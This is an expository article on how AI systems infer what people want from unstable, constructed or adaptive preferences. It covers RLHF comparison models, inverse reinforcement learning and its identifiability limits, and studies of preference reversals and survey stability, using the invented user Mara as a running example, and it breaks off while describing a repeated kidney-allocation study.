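# Inferring what people want when their preferences are unstable or inauthentic

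## Preferences, desires and what can go wrong with them

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what she does and says. Economists have long done it with purchases and surveys. Developers of AI systems now do it too, because an assistant that answers questions, books travel or picks the next video has to act on some estimate of what its user wants, and few users ever write that down. The task is hard because people often choose something other than what they said they wanted, give different answers at different times, or have come by their wants in ways someone could object to.

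### Wanting, preferring and choosing

Preferences and desires are different, though everyday speech conflates them. A *preference* is comparative, meaning that a person favours one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts it with notions such as "is desired", which evaluate a single item. A *desire*, or want, is an attitude towards a single thing or state of affairs that attracts the person.

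Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a woman who wants tea will typically make some, feel the urge to if she cannot, find the thought of it pleasant and judge that tea seems a good idea. The most widely held theory treats only the first of these as essential, and holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Even on that theory, a desire may never lead to action, because a stronger desire can override it. A desire can also remain inactive for months, like a wish for new skates in someone who rarely thinks about them. A person can therefore want both sleep and another video at the same moment, while preferring one of them.

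A *choice* is an action. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without referring to states of mind. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. A preference defined this way is called a *revealed preference*. For her choices to yield a coherent ranking, she should not take X and leave Y on one occasion, then take Y and leave X on another. Ordinary politeness is enough to break this rule. A dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but takes it when there is also an orange. Her taste for apples is the same both times, but with the orange there she can take the apple without taking the last piece of fruit.

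Most economists did not fully follow Samuelson, and there are good reasons to distinguish preferences from choices. Choices also depend on beliefs: someone choosing a degree course acts on what she thinks it will lead to as well as on how much she values that result. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. To learn about those preferences, one has to ask, and the answer is a *stated preference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can treat such an answer as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

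*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, but few think that satisfying a preference always adds to it. Some preferences rest on false beliefs, and some concern other people or social justice and have little to do with the chooser's own life. Choices reflect all of these preferences at once, so it is hard to tie one notion of preference closely to both choice and welfare.

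In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define "normative preferences" as those that represent a person's actual interests, and describe cases in which choices are a poor guide to them. One case concerns four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the firm. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. The new default is unlikely to have changed what so many people wanted for their retirement.

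### Mara's three cases

Mara, an invented user of an AI assistant, watches videos past midnight on eight nights in ten, and every morning she says she wanted to sleep. Her revealed preference is for videos and her stated preference is for sleep. The pattern holds week after week, and neither want has a suspicious origin, since most people like both rest and entertainment.

A person can get into this position without being wrong about any fact. Adapting a numerical example from Beshears and colleagues, suppose that by switching off at midnight Mara loses 4 units of enjoyment and gains 6 units of benefit the next day, and that she counts anything not immediate at half its size. In the morning, both the loss and the benefit are in the future, so she weighs them as −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1 and plans to sleep. At midnight the loss is immediate, the sum becomes −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she keeps watching.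 The economists call this pattern *present bias*, and conclude that revealed preferences cannot settle what is in such a person's interest without some further assumption. The morning view may not be the right one, since in the morning Mara gives up nothing by wanting to sleep that night.

Mara's words and actions can conflict without any change in her preference, although the present-bias account gives some support to treating her case as instability, a preference that flips twice a day. For example, she might say at midnight, with the video running, that she would rather be asleep, and then keep watching, with no time for her preference to change in between. If the player starts each new video automatically, she may hardly be deciding to continue at all, much like someone who stays in a default savings plan.

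Her second difficulty is about work. When the assistant asks whether she would like to change jobs, she says yes in March and no in April, and in May she is leaning towards yes again. Her conduct matches her words, since she reads job advertisements in the months when she says yes and ignores them in the others. Her reasons (pay, colleagues and some boredom) are ordinary. But her answer keeps changing, and if the jobs on offer have stayed the same, she has an *unstable preference*.

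Several different things could explain it. Mara may have heard a rumour of layoffs, which would change her beliefs but not her basic values. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income explain much of what looks like changing taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against extending this to every case, citing shifts that come with hormones, blood sugar and age, and the experience of outgrowing what one used to love. Another possibility is that Mara has no complete ranking to report. Some gaps in a person's preferences close once she reflects or learns more, some could close in more than one way, and some never close because she cannot compare the goods at stake on a common scale. Some researchers also hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked, so the wording and setting of the question affect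 the answer.

The third case looks the least troubling from outside. Mara has never wanted further study. She has never applied for a course and has always said she is not interested, so her choices match what she says, and neither has changed. But when she was a child, adults told her that study was not for people like her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people who have had few opportunities and little hope may come to accept going without. A preference shaped in this way by few or bad options is called an *adaptive preference*.

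Outside influence alone cannot be what makes Mara's history worrying, since people also pick up their favourite ice hockey team from others and can get a love of books from their parents. Theories of authenticity, which try to say what makes a desire a person's own, disagree about what distinguishes these cases from hers. Mara may also simply not care for study, like many people who have had every encouragement. Her choices and answers would look the same either way, so an assistant with access only to those cannot tell which is true.

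### How AI systems learn from comparisons

Developers of language models rely heavily on human feedback to fit a system to what people like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments about its answers, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use these judgments to train a *reward function*, a rule that gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the model to produce answers with higher scores. This is now one of several stages of training. Another stage uses tasks whose results can be verified without asking what people prefer, as in mathematics. The comparisons mainly affect style, tone and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define.

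The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and chose the clip that was closer to the task described. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand.

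To get from comparisons to scores, they used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. If A's score is higher by 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. A computer adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount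 of value.

The formula allows a person to answer differently on different occasions, but it assumes that each option has one fixed score for that person and that all the variation is noise around the gap between two scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise describes the model as an account of how an unreliable judge with an underlying utility function produces answers. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data.

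Mara's choices show the effect of this assumption. Over ten nights she chose videos eight times and sleep twice, which gives videos a lead of about 1.39. Every morning she favoured sleep, and no finite gap fits a unanimous record exactly. If the assistant pools the two records, it has eight verdicts for videos and twelve for sleep, and the best fit puts sleep ahead by about 0.41. The fitted formula then predicts that she will favour videos 40% of the time, although she favoured them 80% of the time at night and never in the morning.

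Her answers about work would cause a different error. If over a year she favours leaving in six months and staying in the other six, the two options get equal scores. They would also get equal scores for a colleague who does not care where he works, or for someone who wanted to stay for the first six months and has wanted to leave ever since. Her answers about further study would show no noticeable error, because they are perfectly consistent and a large gap in scores will fit them well.

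Developers can loosen the assumption. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward function for each user, so Mara's scores need not be an average of everyone's, but the formula for each user is the same as before. A developer could also let the score depend on the time of day, so that videos get one score at midnight and another at breakfast. That would predict Mara's behaviour much better, but it wouldn't determine which of the two scores the assistant should act on.

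### What a system could aim at

That last question is about the system's goal, and better statistics will not answer it. In 2020, Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, listed six candidate goals that people in the field still use. The differences between these goals become clear when Mara asks her assistant for "one last video" around midnight.

| Target | The system does | With Mara's request |
|---|---|---|
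| Instructions | what she tells it to do | plays one video, even if it lasts three hours |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | picks a short one and stops there |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | lines up several, since she usually keeps watching |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | acts on a guess about what she would ask for with the next day's tiredness in view |
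| Interests | what is objectively best for her | suggests bed, if sleep would do her more good |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | weighs her rest against her right to decide, by that standard |

Gabriel finds problems with each. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as it did for King Midas when his food turned to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful even when the system understands them perfectly. With revealed preferences, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people sometimes choose what harms them or settle for what deprivation has taught them to expect. To use informed preferences, the system must correct what it observes, and on David Hume's view of reason, a well-informed person who reasons without error could still want to harm herself. Interests are easier to study, since most people agree that they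 include health, security and friendship, but an action such as theft can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. For values, the difficulty is whose values to use and who decides. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption, stated or not, that a system that behaves as people prefer will also act in line with their values. Asking people to compare answers does not by itself determine which target on Gabriel's list a system is fitted to. A person judging answers A and B may choose A because it follows the instruction to the letter, because it guesses what the user meant, or because she thinks it would do the user good. All three judgments enter the data as a preference for A over B, so the fitting procedure treats them alike.

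## Inferring wants from choices

Someone who compares two answers for a developer knows that the developer wants her opinion. Most of what Mara does in a day, such as opening a video, closing a job advertisement or going to bed, isn't meant to tell anyone her preferences. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer what a person wants from such behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

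*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that economists have long worked on nearly the same problem. Extrapolating directly from what people do, without estimating a reward function, tends to fail when circumstances change. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past data are of little help in predicting what Danes would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners value and used those estimates to calculate how owners would behave at other tax rates. An assistant faces a similar problem whenever it has to act for Mara in a situation where it has never observed her.

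### From behaviour to a reward function

A system that infers wants from choices first records what a person did and what else she could have done. Its developers supply a model of how people get from what they value to what they do. The system then searches for the reward function that, given this model, makes the recorded behaviour most likely.

The usual model is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

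P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Each action a has a weight that rises exponentially with its value, and dividing by the total weight of all the options gives probabilities that add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to turn comparisons into scores. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value, usually discounted, of whatever is likely to follow. Pressing play at midnight, for example, brings some enjoyment at once but also a later bedtime.

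Economists usually explain the randomness by assuming that Mara picks the best option every night, but that something the observer cannot see, such as how tired she is, adds to the value of one option or the other. Others treat the randomness as error on her part. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' version produces exactly the formula above, under a convenient assumption about how the hidden part varies. A good fit therefore cannot show whether Mara's two early nights were mistakes.

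Even if the model is right, behaviour determines only β times the gap in value. Mara chose videos on eight nights in ten, which implies a lead of 1.39 (ln 4) for videos if β = 1, but 0.69 if β = 2.

Sequences of choices add a further ambiguity, because an observer can assign the reward to a different step and still predict the same choices. Mara might like the sleep she gets, or she might like the act of going to bed. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as going to bed reliably brings sleep. If building work next door starts to keep her awake, the predictions differ, because she has less reason to go to bed if she only likes the sleep. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, leaving only a constant undetermined.

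### Three readings of Mara's nights

All of this assumes that Mara tends to choose what she values more. Without that assumption, very different accounts of her fit the same ten nights. The table shows three, all with β = 1.

| Reading | What she does at midnight | Value of video | Value of sleep | Lead of video when she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | favours what she values more | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 − 0 = 1.39 |
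| Perverse | favours what she values less | 0 | 1.39 | −0 + 1.39 = 1.39 |
| Present-biased | halves tomorrow's benefits | 6 | 9.23 | 6 − ½ × 9.23 = 1.39 |

A lead of 1.39 means an 80% chance of video, so the record fits every row equally well, but the rows lead to different advice. An assistant that takes Mara to be rational should line up the next video. If she is perverse, going to bed would leave her 1.39 better off. If she is present-biased, it would leave her 3.23 better off, and she might also welcome an offer at dinner time to switch the player off at midnight.

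Even if Mara is present-biased, her choices fit many different sets of values. If she halves tomorrow's benefits, and values video at 2 and sleep at 1.23, she would also watch on eight nights in ten, since 2 − 0.61 = 1.39. By her own undiscounted values, she would be right to watch. So an assistant could know that Mara has a present bias, and exactly how strong it is, and still not know whether to recommend sleep.

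### Why the simplest explanation is no safer

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, their term for the procedure that turns her values into actions, including its biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They call the proof trivial, because a planner can output the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help.

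Acting on a guess could be a serious mistake. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the observer does, it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not work for preferences. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. That program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. In one, Mara wants nothing at all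 and behaves as she does anyway. In another, she wants at each moment to do exactly what she is doing. In a third, she wants to do anything else and always picks her worst option.

Simplicity does not rule out the perverse reading either. The most sensible account of Mara, biases included, describes what she values and how well she plans. If both are reversed, she values the opposite of everything and is as bad at pursuing those values as she was good at pursuing the original ones. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour and takes only slightly longer to describe.

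However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right account of Mara is the shortest. The proofs assume a language that can express operations like reversing a sign in a few symbols, which seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the account people would actually endorse is more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue for this partly from the detail that a full account of human bias would need, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an assistant cannot use a preference for simple explanations to determine whether Mara wants sleep or dreads it.

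### Modelling the bias

Behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what people want. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a method must either assume how people get from values to actions or learn it from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) took the first course in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They started from the idea that human errors are often systematic. A model that treats errors as random will infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit prefers smoking. They kept the noisy choice rule and added false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a benefit d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its size. This discounting produces the same kind of reversal as Mara's present bias. Their program estimated values, beliefs, discounting and noise together.

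They tested it on a simulated person choosing where to eat. On one walk, the person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store and goes in. On another, the person takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the café. In a set of three walks, the person ended up at the donut store twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour is best explained as an attempt to avoid temptation. If Mara sometimes leaves her phone in the kitchen at ten in the evening, that would be similar evidence.

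Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the three walks, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split and gives the model only weak support. The test also uses human guesses as the standard of accuracy, and the researchers list finding another standard among their priorities.

This approach also assumes that the developers have listed the right biases and described them correctly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a correct description may not be enough to infer what someone wants. In one example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. If she weights rewards one step away by a half and rewards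 two steps away by a third, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 when she considers joining. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. With this same reward function, a person who doesn't foresee her change of heart joins and then goes home without exercising, one who foresees it never joins, and one who sticks to her original plan joins and exercises.

Skalse and Abate then consider an observer who has unlimited data on such people and knows exactly how they discount. They prove that, in almost any environment with a definite end, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in these people but would call for different behaviour from someone who discounts at a constant rate. (The exception is when the constant rate gives the next step the same weight as these people do.) The two present-biased Maras, one with values of 6 and 9.23 and the other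 with 2 and 1.23, are a small example. The proof allows reward to attach to any step, so one way to avoid this ambiguity is to exclude some reward functions in advance.

Using the wrong model of choice is worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which errors in the model still let an observer rank courses of action correctly by the person's reward function. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, the ranking is reliable only when the sole error is a wrong value of β, and if the observer assumes people always choose optimally, no error is safe. With Mara's figures, a wrong β changes the size of the gap between video and sleep, while missing her present bias can change which comes out ahead.

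If a model leaves out a bias, a suitable reward function will not always make up for it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. They then fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model, which assumes that the driver notices everything, and allowed its reward function to include a liking for ice. The fitted driver moved more erratically than the original, sometimes missed the destination, and largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original crossed about equally often.

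When Banerjee and colleagues estimated attention directly, for 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 drives each, they accurately recovered the tendency to overlook ice or traffic cones. Their estimates were less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the drivers watched for them whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator, about twelve minutes of driving per agent was enough. But all the drivers were simulated, and the researchers told their program what the drivers valued. Mara's assistant, by contrast, is trying to learn what she values. The researchers leave estimating attention and values together to future work.

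An apparent bias can also come from the model a researcher fits. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) examines experiments in which people seem to learn more from good news than from bad, and more from news that confirms their choices than from news that contradicts them. Researchers inferred these biases by fitting a model with constant learning rates. Fitting the same model to an artificial learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule produces the same two biases, because a correct learner adjusts less and less as evidence accumulates. An assistant that adjusted for these biases would be correcting an error the learner had not made.

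Developers could instead let the system learn how people err. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes an earlier algorithm that trains on examples of people's behaviour paired with the reward functions behind it. Developers then don't have to assume how Mara errs, but they do have to assume that someone knows what the people in the examples really valued and that Mara resembles those people.

### Other evidence and shared assumptions

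More varied evidence can separate some of the readings. Suppose the assistant asks Mara at noon whether the player should switch off at midnight, and assume that video and sleep are worth the same to her regardless of how she gets them. Both are now in the future, so a present-biased Mara who values video at 6 and sleep at 9.23 halves both and compares 3 with 4.61. She would choose video only 17% of the time. The present-biased Mara with values of 2 and 1.23 would choose it about 60% of the time, while a rational Mara and a perverse Mara would each choose it 80% of the time. Changing the hour of the question can therefore detect a present bias, but it can't show whether a person's choices follow her values or go against them.

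The assistant could try to find that out from what Mara says. Every morning, she says that she wanted to sleep. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have extended noisy rationality to cover what people say as well as what they do. But talking is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A planner that makes Mara say the opposite of what she wants would also fit her statements. To use her words, the assistant has to assume that she is more or less sincere and knows what she wants.

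What a person was paying attention to when she chose can also matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes collecting some demonstrations without guidance, then more after directing the demonstrator's attention to features that the first ones left unclear. Both batches share one reward function, but each gets its own measure of reliability. For Mara, this might mean separating the videos that started by themselves from those she chose after a reminder about an early meeting. This approach also assumes that the reminder changes how carefully she chooses but not her values.

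*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses a related weakness in learning from human feedback. A system that trusts all feedback less in situations where people tend to be biased also discounts the answers of people who resisted the bias. An assistant that ignored everything Mara does after midnight would likewise discard the evidence from the two nights when she went to bed. The paper argues that β should depend on the particular response, which requires the system to have some way to tell which responses show the bias.

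One might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him with a big win and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read that reasoning would know which she wanted. Reading it would require knowing what the states of Alice's brain represent, which is itself a hard problem.

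People make such judgments about each other all the time without reading brains. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. A developer could try to build them in, and almost any set of them would exclude the perverse Mara. But people share them only partly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. These disagreements matter most in cases like Mara's, where both remaining readings are ordinary.

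Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more principled assumption, *resource rationality*, which treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, spare people the effort of planning. Under this assumption, a system can predict which errors people will make without a long list of separate biases, and it gives more weight to decisions that a person thought about for longer. The assumption would also count against the perverse reading, since consistently choosing the worse option saves no effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the approach "may" avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that explains biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments of human ancestors. They objected that it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that it wrongly treats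 human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The objection is weaker against a version that only uses limits on thinking time to predict mistakes. Models that divide a platform's user into an impulsive and a reflective system, and economists' methods for correcting choices, also depend on assumptions of this kind.

### Whether there is a reward function to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have reward functions, so there may be none to find for Mara. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values such as health, beauty or honesty, and that a single scale of reward leaves those reasons out. A single scale also requires that a person can always weigh one value against another. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may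 prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. They also point out that a reward function that scores each moment separately can't easily represent wants that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise. They conclude that utility functions represent people's preferences only approximately at best.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines those evaluations as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and then acts on the result. An assistant using this model to interpret Mara's changing answers about work could record that she rates the pay one way and her colleagues another, and has no settled way of trading them off. A single pair of scores would lose that information. They offer the model as a proposal for further research and acknowledge that choices alone may reveal too little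 about a person's values to fill in the stages.

The usual reply is that an approximation can be good enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, saying that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact. Rawat and Rust describe what may be the largest application so far, in which researchers at Google fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps. The function captured how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions about new circumstances hold for every reward function that fits the data, so making them doesn't require finding the true one.

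Whether this answers the sceptics depends on what the approximation is for. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour that gives every action some chance can be explained as noisily rational, so a perfect fit does not show that the fitted reward is the person's own. Skalse and Abate say this matters little if the aim is to imitate someone, but a great deal if the aim is to find out what she prefers. With routes the two aims mostly coincide, because drivers have little reason to regret the roads they usually take. Mara, however, says every morning that she regrets the night before. The rational reading predicts her nights as well as any other, but an assistant that also uses it to decide what to offer her will keep offering videos.

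## Telling noise from a change of mind

Mara's answers about work raise a different problem than her nights do. In March she wanted to change jobs, in April she did not, and in May she was leaning towards it again. An assistant could treat the April answer as noise around a fixed preference, or as a sign that her preference had changed. The difference matters because the assistant should average over noise but follow a change of mind.

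### Why the same question gets different answers

Mara may have answered in April without reading the question properly, or at the end of a good week. The question may also have been worded differently. "Do you want to leave your team?" draws attention to what she would lose, while "Would you like a new job?" draws attention to what she might gain. She may have learned something about the job market, or about herself. Or she may have had no answer ready and put one together from whatever came to mind.

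What comes to mind can depend on recent events. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short written answers about how AI systems should behave. They treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by what people had recently come across in the media. Nobody in the survey answered the question twice, so this is an interpretation.

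Inattention is easier to test. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people over up to ten sessions in two weeks. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs of patients, but departed from it 12–14% of the time on three harder pairs.

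Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. When asked to confirm each choice, people changed it less than 2% of the time. Excluding the quick answers did not make the rest more consistent. On the hard pairs, people also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score the patients. Participants were less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer, as the noisy choice formula predicts. Some may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case a different answer on another day would not reflect a change of view.

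### Preferences put together on the spot

Other contradictions run mostly in one direction, which close calls alone would not explain. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes a classic experiment that offered students pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

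The 173 students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether mistakes could explain why students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They assumed that each student had one true preference but made errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. No combination of rates fitted the results. Under the closest fit, contradictions would be equally common in both directions, but students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite 3.1% of the time. Students also felt as strongly about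 the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so indifference is an unlikely explanation.

Their explanation is that the two tasks lead people to think differently. A person naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. That inflates the price of a long shot much more than that of a safe bet. Choosing has no such starting point. A second experiment, which asked for buying prices instead, produced fewer reversals but supported this account. Prize size affected which bet people priced higher but not which they chose, while loss size affected choices but not prices.

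Preference reversals persisted at higher stakes. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and could reconsider every answer. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino too.

After the third experiment, the researchers tried to talk 11 of the students out of their contradictions. One argument was a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had finally priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, although he had chosen the safe bet all three times. If he buys the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers and sells that for 400, he ends up with neither bet and 150 fewer points.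 Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

These results are among the main evidence for *preference construction*, the view that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. An assistant could run into the same problem with Mara. She might choose a secure job over a riskier one with a large bonus, but then name a larger sum when asked how much money it would take for her to give up the riskier offer than the secure one. Neither answer is necessarily a mistake, and she might contradict herself in the same way if the assistant asked both questions again.

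### What a series of answers can show

Suppose a researcher puts the same question to many people twice, and 15% of them switch. Noise alone could produce this. If each person gives the answer she doesn't favour with probability q, independently each time, her two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

2q(1 − q) = 0.15

This gives q ≈ 0.08, so people give the answer they favour about 92% of the time. But the researcher would see the same 15% if nobody ever slipped and 15% of people had changed their minds for good. Two rounds of answers can't separate these explanations.

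Asking a third time can help tell noise from a change of mind. If only noise is at work, people who said A and then B gave one of those answers by mistake. Without any prior idea of which option they favour, either answer is equally likely to be the mistake, so half of them should say A the third time and half should say B. If they have changed their minds for good, they should all say B again.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) applied this reasoning to the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or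 129 people, should have kept their new answer in the third interview, and 147 did.

Kiley and Vaisey take the excess of 18 as evidence of lasting change in less than 1% of the sample. That is probably a little low. If 37 people, still only 1.6% of the sample, had changed for good, and half of the other 220 had kept their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 survey measures this way and found no evidence of lasting change for about 40% of them. By their estimate, lasting change never exceeded 5% of the sample.

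Four years is a short time, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running surveys that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. A lasting change in answers can also come from a change in what the question refers to. Americans' confidence in the executive branch shifted more durably than almost anything else Kiley and Vaisey measured, but mainly in the group whose first two interviews took place before and after a change of president.

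With a single person, the series of answers has to be longer. If Mara says yes once and then no four times, the yes may have been the slip. Suppose instead that she answers once a month for a year and says yes six times and no six times. If her chance of saying yes were the same every month, all 924 possible orders would be equally likely, and only two of them have six of one answer followed by six of the other. An assistant that saw either of those two would have good reason to think something had changed. Whatever the order, a slip rate of 8% would produce an even split only about once in 6,000 such years, so if her preference is fixed at all, she must be close to indifferent.

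Her record so far counts against a lasting change in April, since she was leaning towards yes again a month later. But her April answer was probably sincere rather than a mistake, because she ignored job advertisements that month. Kiley and Vaisey point out that their method cannot distinguish an error from a real but brief change of heart, because both disappear by the next interview.

### The kidney study

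Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney task with many more people. They invited participants to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. In each session, participants decided between 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as time on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of the 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

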